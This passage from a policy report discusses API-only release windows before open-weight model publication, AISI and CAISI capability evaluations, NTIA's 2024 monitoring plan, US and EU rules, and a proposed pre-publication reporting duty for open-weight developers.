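Closed models provide an earlier and longer period of observation. AISI reported in July 2026 that open-weight models lag closed ones in cyber capability by four to seven months, five to nine times as long as Mistral's 23-day window. Providers of closed models can use that time to learn how people misuse a given level of ability before anyone can download a model that has it.

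AISI reached its estimate by matching open-weight models with older closed ones. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, on 70 short hacking tasks. On longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because there were fewer simulations than short tasks.

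The lag appears to be shrinking, since AISI measured six to ten months through most of 2025. The true lag may be slightly shorter than four to seven months, because AISI did not try special methods to get the most out of the open-weight models. AISI also warned that its results did not predict how quickly open-weight models would match the large advances that closed models made in April 2026. Less than five months after those advances, GLM-5.3 came close to one of the closed models, Mythos Preview, on a test of building exploits.

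Even so, the lag is long enough to improve the chance of detecting rare misuse. If there is one serious attempt a year and monitoring recognises half of all attempts, the chance of detecting at least one in four to seven months is 15 to 25 per cent. If three companies serve similar models and each attracts attempts at that rate, the chance rises to between 39 and 58 per cent. In the example with a loss of 40, detecting no attempts at any of the three companies during the lag would be strong enough evidence to justify publication, unlike a single company's 23-day window with no detections.

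To use this record, the developer first has to decide which closed model its own resembles. GLM-5.2 resembled Opus 4.6 on short tasks and Opus 4.5 on long attacks, and a third model might be the best match in biology. The developer can then ask what people tried to do with those models, which attempts succeeded and whether any of the feared harms occurred. The answers could justify releasing the weights as well as withholding them. If millions of people had used a similar closed model for six months and investigators had found very little serious misuse, some of the original fears would look less plausible.

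Closed models have stronger safeguards than open-weight ones, which limits the comparison. AISI reported that safeguards barely hindered its tests of the open-weight models, and that DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a request but usually complied when it was repeated. Prices also differ, with a long simulated attack costing about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus, an attacker could make about 70 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did worse on these attacks.

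Some closed models also produce little evidence about how the public would use them. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so its logs could not show what people outside those organisations would do with a model that capable. Meta plans a fully private mode for its personal agents that would leave even its own investigators with no record of what users do.

Other developers also need the evidence before their models catch up. The earliest cases in Anthropic's 2026 misuse report were at least seven months old when it came out, and by then an open-weight model could have had the same abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI have little commercial reason to help a competitor decide when to release its weights, so a government institute such as AISI may be better placed to collect their findings and pass on warnings.

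Zuckerberg has proposed giving governments early versions of models, saved during training. This could allow more time to prepare without delaying release, because government engineers could start looking for vulnerabilities before the model was finished. But they would learn nothing about public misuse, and later training could add abilities that the early version lacked.

If an open-weight model overtakes the closed ones, there is no older model of similar strength to learn from. The developer's own window is then much more valuable, because it is the first chance anyone has to see what the public does with such a model.

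## Whether windows serve a policy of monitoring before restricting

Officials who want to monitor open-weight models before restricting any have to judge many models using only what developers publish or choose to share, whereas a developer decides about one model and has its logs. The US government set out a detailed plan for this monitoring in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA). API-only windows could supply some of the evidence the plan calls for, but so far they have supplied very little.

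### The 2024 plan

In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that told the Commerce Department, of which NTIA is part, to report on powerful models with widely available weights and recommend a policy. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Its report covers models with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. It considered three policies:

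- The government could restrict some weights through bans, export controls, licences or compulsory staged release. This might keep dangerous models from criminals and hostile states, but it would hinder safety research, and other countries could publish similar models anyway.
- It could monitor the field and build up its ability to respond. This would preserve the benefits of open weights and buy time, at some cost to the government and to small companies.
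- It could leave open weights alone or subsidise them. This would burden developers least, but the government would understand the risks less well and find it harder to reduce them.

NTIA chose monitoring because the evidence did not show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. Models were changing too fast for anyone to extrapolate from them. NTIA could not say, for example, whether open weights helped cyberattackers more than defenders. It added that a ban on publication would cut off the evidence that could settle such questions.

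The argument that restricting weights means losing evidence is weaker if developers serve their models through an API first, because outsiders can then produce evidence while the weights stay private. NTIA knew of staged release, but it classed mandatory staged release as a restriction, and it wanted to avoid restrictions for now.

| Step | What NTIA wanted the government to do | Powers and resources this would take |
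|---|---|---|
| Collect evidence | Test and audit models, including closed ones, fund research and track a portfolio of risks | Authority to compel audits and disclosures where appropriate, and access to closed models |
| Evaluate it | Compare indicators with thresholds and measure how far open models trail closed ones | Benchmarks, and staff with technical, legal and social-science expertise |
| Act on it | Limit access to weights, or reduce the harm in some other way | Authority to require licences or hosted-only access and to keep weights off sharing sites, perhaps under export-control law or a new act of Congress |

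For each risk, officials would choose indicators, a threshold for each and possible responses. Indicators can be technical, such as whether AI agents can manipulate their surroundings, or social, such as how many people use a system or how easy it is to buy the materials for a weapon. NTIA also listed ten factors for deciding which models deserve attention: parameters, computing power, training data, design, versatility, known risks, number of users, unplanned abilities, test results and the kinds of information a model handles. It warned against relying on size alone. For example, Llama 3 8B was too small to meet the order's definition, but on several benchmarks it outperformed Llama 2 70B, which did meet it.

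NTIA stressed leading indicators, which are signs of what open-weight models will soon be able to do. The best available indicator is what closed models can already do. NTIA called the time before open-weight models catch up the "policymaking runway", and AISI measured this gap at four to seven months for cyber skills. Restrictions work best during this time, because it may be impossible to remove a capability from circulation once an open-weight model has it.

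An appendix shows how the method might work for the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon. Experts would estimate how much training a person needs to build it with the model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a relevant master's degree could build it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restrictions, officials should consider restricting either that class of models or the materials. If building it took a doctorate and heavily regulated materials, officials could choose not to act.

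Officials would need red-teaming and expert judgement to make either of these estimates, which they could not get from API logs. Malicious fine-tuning therefore fits NTIA's example better than a window does. A window could show how many people try to get such help, which the example leaves out.

NTIA acknowledged that the government still lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks or respond to them. It also acknowledged that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after someone had developed or released a model with the dangerous capability.

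### Who has to prove what

Advocates of open models welcomed NTIA's report. New America's Open Technology Institute, in *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), praised NTIA for recognising how open models can benefit public safety, competition and research. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, highlighted the finding that there was too little evidence to justify restrictions. Under NTIA's approach, the government has to show that publishing the weights adds risks that substantially outweigh the benefits, rather than the developer having to prove that its model is safe.

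Özcan and colleagues put the burden on the developer. They wrote in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but that this was not evidence of safety. Few people were tracking the danger in advance, so people might discover that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold only after criminals had used it.

When nobody has good evidence, NTIA's rule allows the developer to publish the weights, while Özcan and colleagues would keep the most capable models private. A window matters more under Özcan and colleagues' rule, because a developer that must demonstrate safety has a reason to collect evidence and share it. Under NTIA's rule, a developer that looks for misuse can only find reasons not to publish.

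OpenAI had taken a position between these in its comment to NTIA in March 2024. It wanted developers to assess the catastrophic risks of any model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to train, however they planned to release it. For open weights, it also wanted them to test versions that a malicious user could make by fine-tuning. If a model proved severely dangerous, the developer could limit its API or warn infrastructure providers before a wide release, to give others time to prepare.

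To support the case for APIs, OpenAI cited its work with Microsoft to find and disrupt state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running the models themselves. This example is good evidence for permanent monitoring but weaker evidence for a short window, since OpenAI also said it had learned about the misuse of GPT-3-level models over several years.

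The 2024 proposal's cost threshold now looks too high. Training gpt-oss-120b cost only about $4 million in computing, so the proposal would probably have exempted it, even though it was the open-weight model that OpenAI tested most thoroughly, in 2025.

### What became of the monitoring

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. According to PPC Land (2026), this ended a mandatory system of government review. NTIA's plan could have built on that system. In July 2025, the White House published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open-weight models and left release decisions to developers, and it directed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate leading Chinese models. NTIA had expected CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, to test models before and after deployment.

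CAISI's evaluations are the part of NTIA's plan that the government has come closest to carrying out. NIST (2025), CAISI's parent agency, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking that November, and Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* describes a test from April 2026. The fullest account is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

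| Model | Weights public | Government evaluation | One finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | May 2025 | Published 30 September 2025 | With a common jailbreak, it answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US models |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | Carried out the same month | The most capable Chinese model when it came out |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Carried out the same month | About eight months behind the best US models overall |
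| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | Dated 8 July 2026 | Hacking skills similar to those of Opus 4.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | Published 23 July 2026, with AISI | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking, but well below the best US models |

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, but it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. Z.ai had published no results for hacking skills, safeguards or resistance to hijacking, so without CAISI's tests, officials would have had nothing to compare. CAISI did not remove the model's refusals, so it describes its results as only a lower bound.

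Only the evaluation of K3 appeared before the weights, early enough to influence the release. UK AISI and CAISI based their overall estimate of its hacking ability on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for other models. K3 never gained full control of a target on that benchmark, while the best models averaged 20 successes. AISI planned to run its usual, more thorough tests once the weights were public, when nobody could reverse the release.

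In June 2026, the government tried to get access earlier. An executive order told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers could give them a model for up to 30 days. According to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the scheme covers models that cross a threshold on classified tests of hacking ability, and the order rules out compulsory licensing. Pillsbury, another law firm, says the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

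PPC Land describes the 30 days as coming before public release, but both law firms say they come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. The officials' 30 days would therefore end before a window like Mistral's began. They could learn what the model can do, but not how the public uses it.

The scheme probably reaches very few open-weight developers. Hess reported that the guidelines exempt open-weight models made by American companies. Chinese companies have little reason to hand an unreleased model to the NSA.

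### The dispute over Chinese models

Kimi K3 also started a public argument about whether to go beyond monitoring. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the Trump administration considered sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies, but not Anthropic, responded by signing Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which urged Washington not to restrict open-weight models. The letter points out that open-source software now supports most of the internet.

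Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had put the two companies on the same side, against researchers and start-ups. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect large companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The objection is serious because companies that sell closed models gain if the government examines open ones more closely.

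Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who probably operate outside legitimate businesses. He wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

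Amodei also disputed the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, an attacker might quickly turn a virus into a weapon while defenders needed years to prepare. He wanted testing before release to settle such questions.

Mandatory tests would give officials the comparable evidence that NTIA wanted before publication. They would also address part of the charge of regulatory capture if they applied equally to Anthropic's own models. But capability tests cannot measure how many people want to misuse a model, and Amodei accepts that the system would have to be global, including China, to work.

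The US government has not adopted a general ban on Chinese open-weight models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found in October that it was relying on procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues against banning the Chinese models and against ignoring their risks.

In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported after a seven-month investigation that American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but that much of this use is hard to track. They compared this to the case of Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telephone equipment. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. Officials acted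 on that warning years too late, so more evidence would not have been enough.

The committees also cite a case of actual harm. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. People can use DeepSeek's models through an API as well as download them, so the attack does not prove that publishing the weights caused the harm. Under a monitoring policy, officials have to judge events like this one, but the US government has published no threshold for doing so.

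### What reaches open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act goes further than anything in American federal law. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can have a model withdrawn from the EU market, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

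Offering a model in Europe through an API counts as putting it on the market, so a developer's main risk assessment is due when the window opens. The developer has to revise it if something undermines its conclusions, but no rule requires the developer to report what it learned during the window. Özcan and colleagues note that the Code of Practice concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release because open weights are so hard to monitor afterwards.

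California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to the largest developers whether or not they publish weights. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they deploy a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. They do not have to say how many people used the model or how well they looked for misuse.

### What the policy needs and what windows supply

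| Need | What the windows of 2026 supplied |
|---|---|
| Comparable data | Test scores and refusal rates that each company chose for itself |
| Published data | Almost nothing from the logs |
| Many developers | A handful of volunteers |
| Time to act | Most results came with the weights or later |
| Authority to act | The developer could stop, but no American official had a clear power to make it do so |

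Some test scores are fairly easy to compare. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai published results on CyberGym and ExploitBench, which outsiders can also run. But even official scores vary. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 about 21 per cent on ExploitBench on 8 July, and the joint assessment of K3 gave the same model 24 per cent two weeks later. A three-point gap between two companies' models could easily reflect variation between assessments rather than a difference in ability.

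Counts of misuse are much harder to compare. Suppose two developers each report 50 confirmed cases. The first has 10 million users, logs every request and finds 80 per cent of the accounts planted by its own testers. The second has a million users, logs half of their requests and finds 40 per cent of the planted accounts. If people behave the same way whether or not they are logged, the first developer has about six malicious users per million and the second has 250, about 40 times as many.

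Officials also need a way to act on what they learn. NIST can write standards but cannot enforce them. The export-control order that made Anthropic suspend two closed models in June shows that the government can move fast against an American company. NTIA had already named export-control law as a possible basis for restricting weights. But the government has less power over a Chinese developer. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 when it was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what American companies may export to it.

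### The smallest useful reporting duty

A short notice before publication would fill most of the gap in evidence. Any developer planning to publish the most capable open-weight model so far, as measured by an agreed set of tests, would send CAISI or the AI Office five items at least 14 days in advance:

1. how long the public has used the exact version it will publish, and how many people have used it;
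2. what share of their requests it logged and searched;
3. how many planted test accounts its monitoring team found;
4. how many cases of serious misuse it confirmed, and in how many the model gave real help;
5. the model's highest scores on the agreed tests after malicious fine-tuning.

The agency would publish the figures when the weights came out and keep case details confidential. Fourteen days is a compromise between 22 days, the time from GLM-5.2's release to the date on CAISI's report, and the week between K3's launch and the more limited assessment of it.

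The duty should apply to any developer that publishes weights, whether or not it had an API window first. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the duty by publishing the weights on the first day. A developer without a window would report zero API users and submit only its test results.

This would have made some of the 2026 windows look less reassuring. Meta would have filed on 1 October, 57 days after it launched Muse Spark 1.2, but would have had to report that no member of the public had used the version with extra safety training. Mistral would have had nine days of data on Large 4, which it was still changing. Moonshot would have had to file before it launched K3, so its notice would have contained no record of public use unless it had lengthened the window.

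A notice would not give officials the power to stop a release, but they could still warn software makers and hospitals, ask the developer to wait, or use export controls if the law allowed it. Officials could also be given the power to postpone publication once, for perhaps 30 days. NTIA would have classed this power as a restriction, and some commenters on its plan argued that the First Amendment protects sharing weights.

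Even the notice alone has drawbacks. A developer that searches hard for misuse will report more of it than one that barely looks, and newspapers may quote the count without the figures that put it in context. Officials may also read too much into a report of no misuse. If people attempt some kind of catastrophic misuse once a year and monitoring recognises half of all attempts, a 23-day window has only about a 3 per cent chance of revealing it. Users would lose some privacy if companies logged more to fill in the form. NTIA itself warned that compulsory disclosure could be intrusive, expose trade secrets and burden small companies most. Limiting the duty to new leaders among open-weight models would spare most small companies, but not one that built such a model.

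An American law would also miss many of the models that matter most, since people download Chinese open-weight models more often than American ones. The EU could require the same notice from any company that offers its model in Europe. If a developer ignored both requirements, CAISI would have to download the weights and start testing after their public release, as it did with GLM-5.2.
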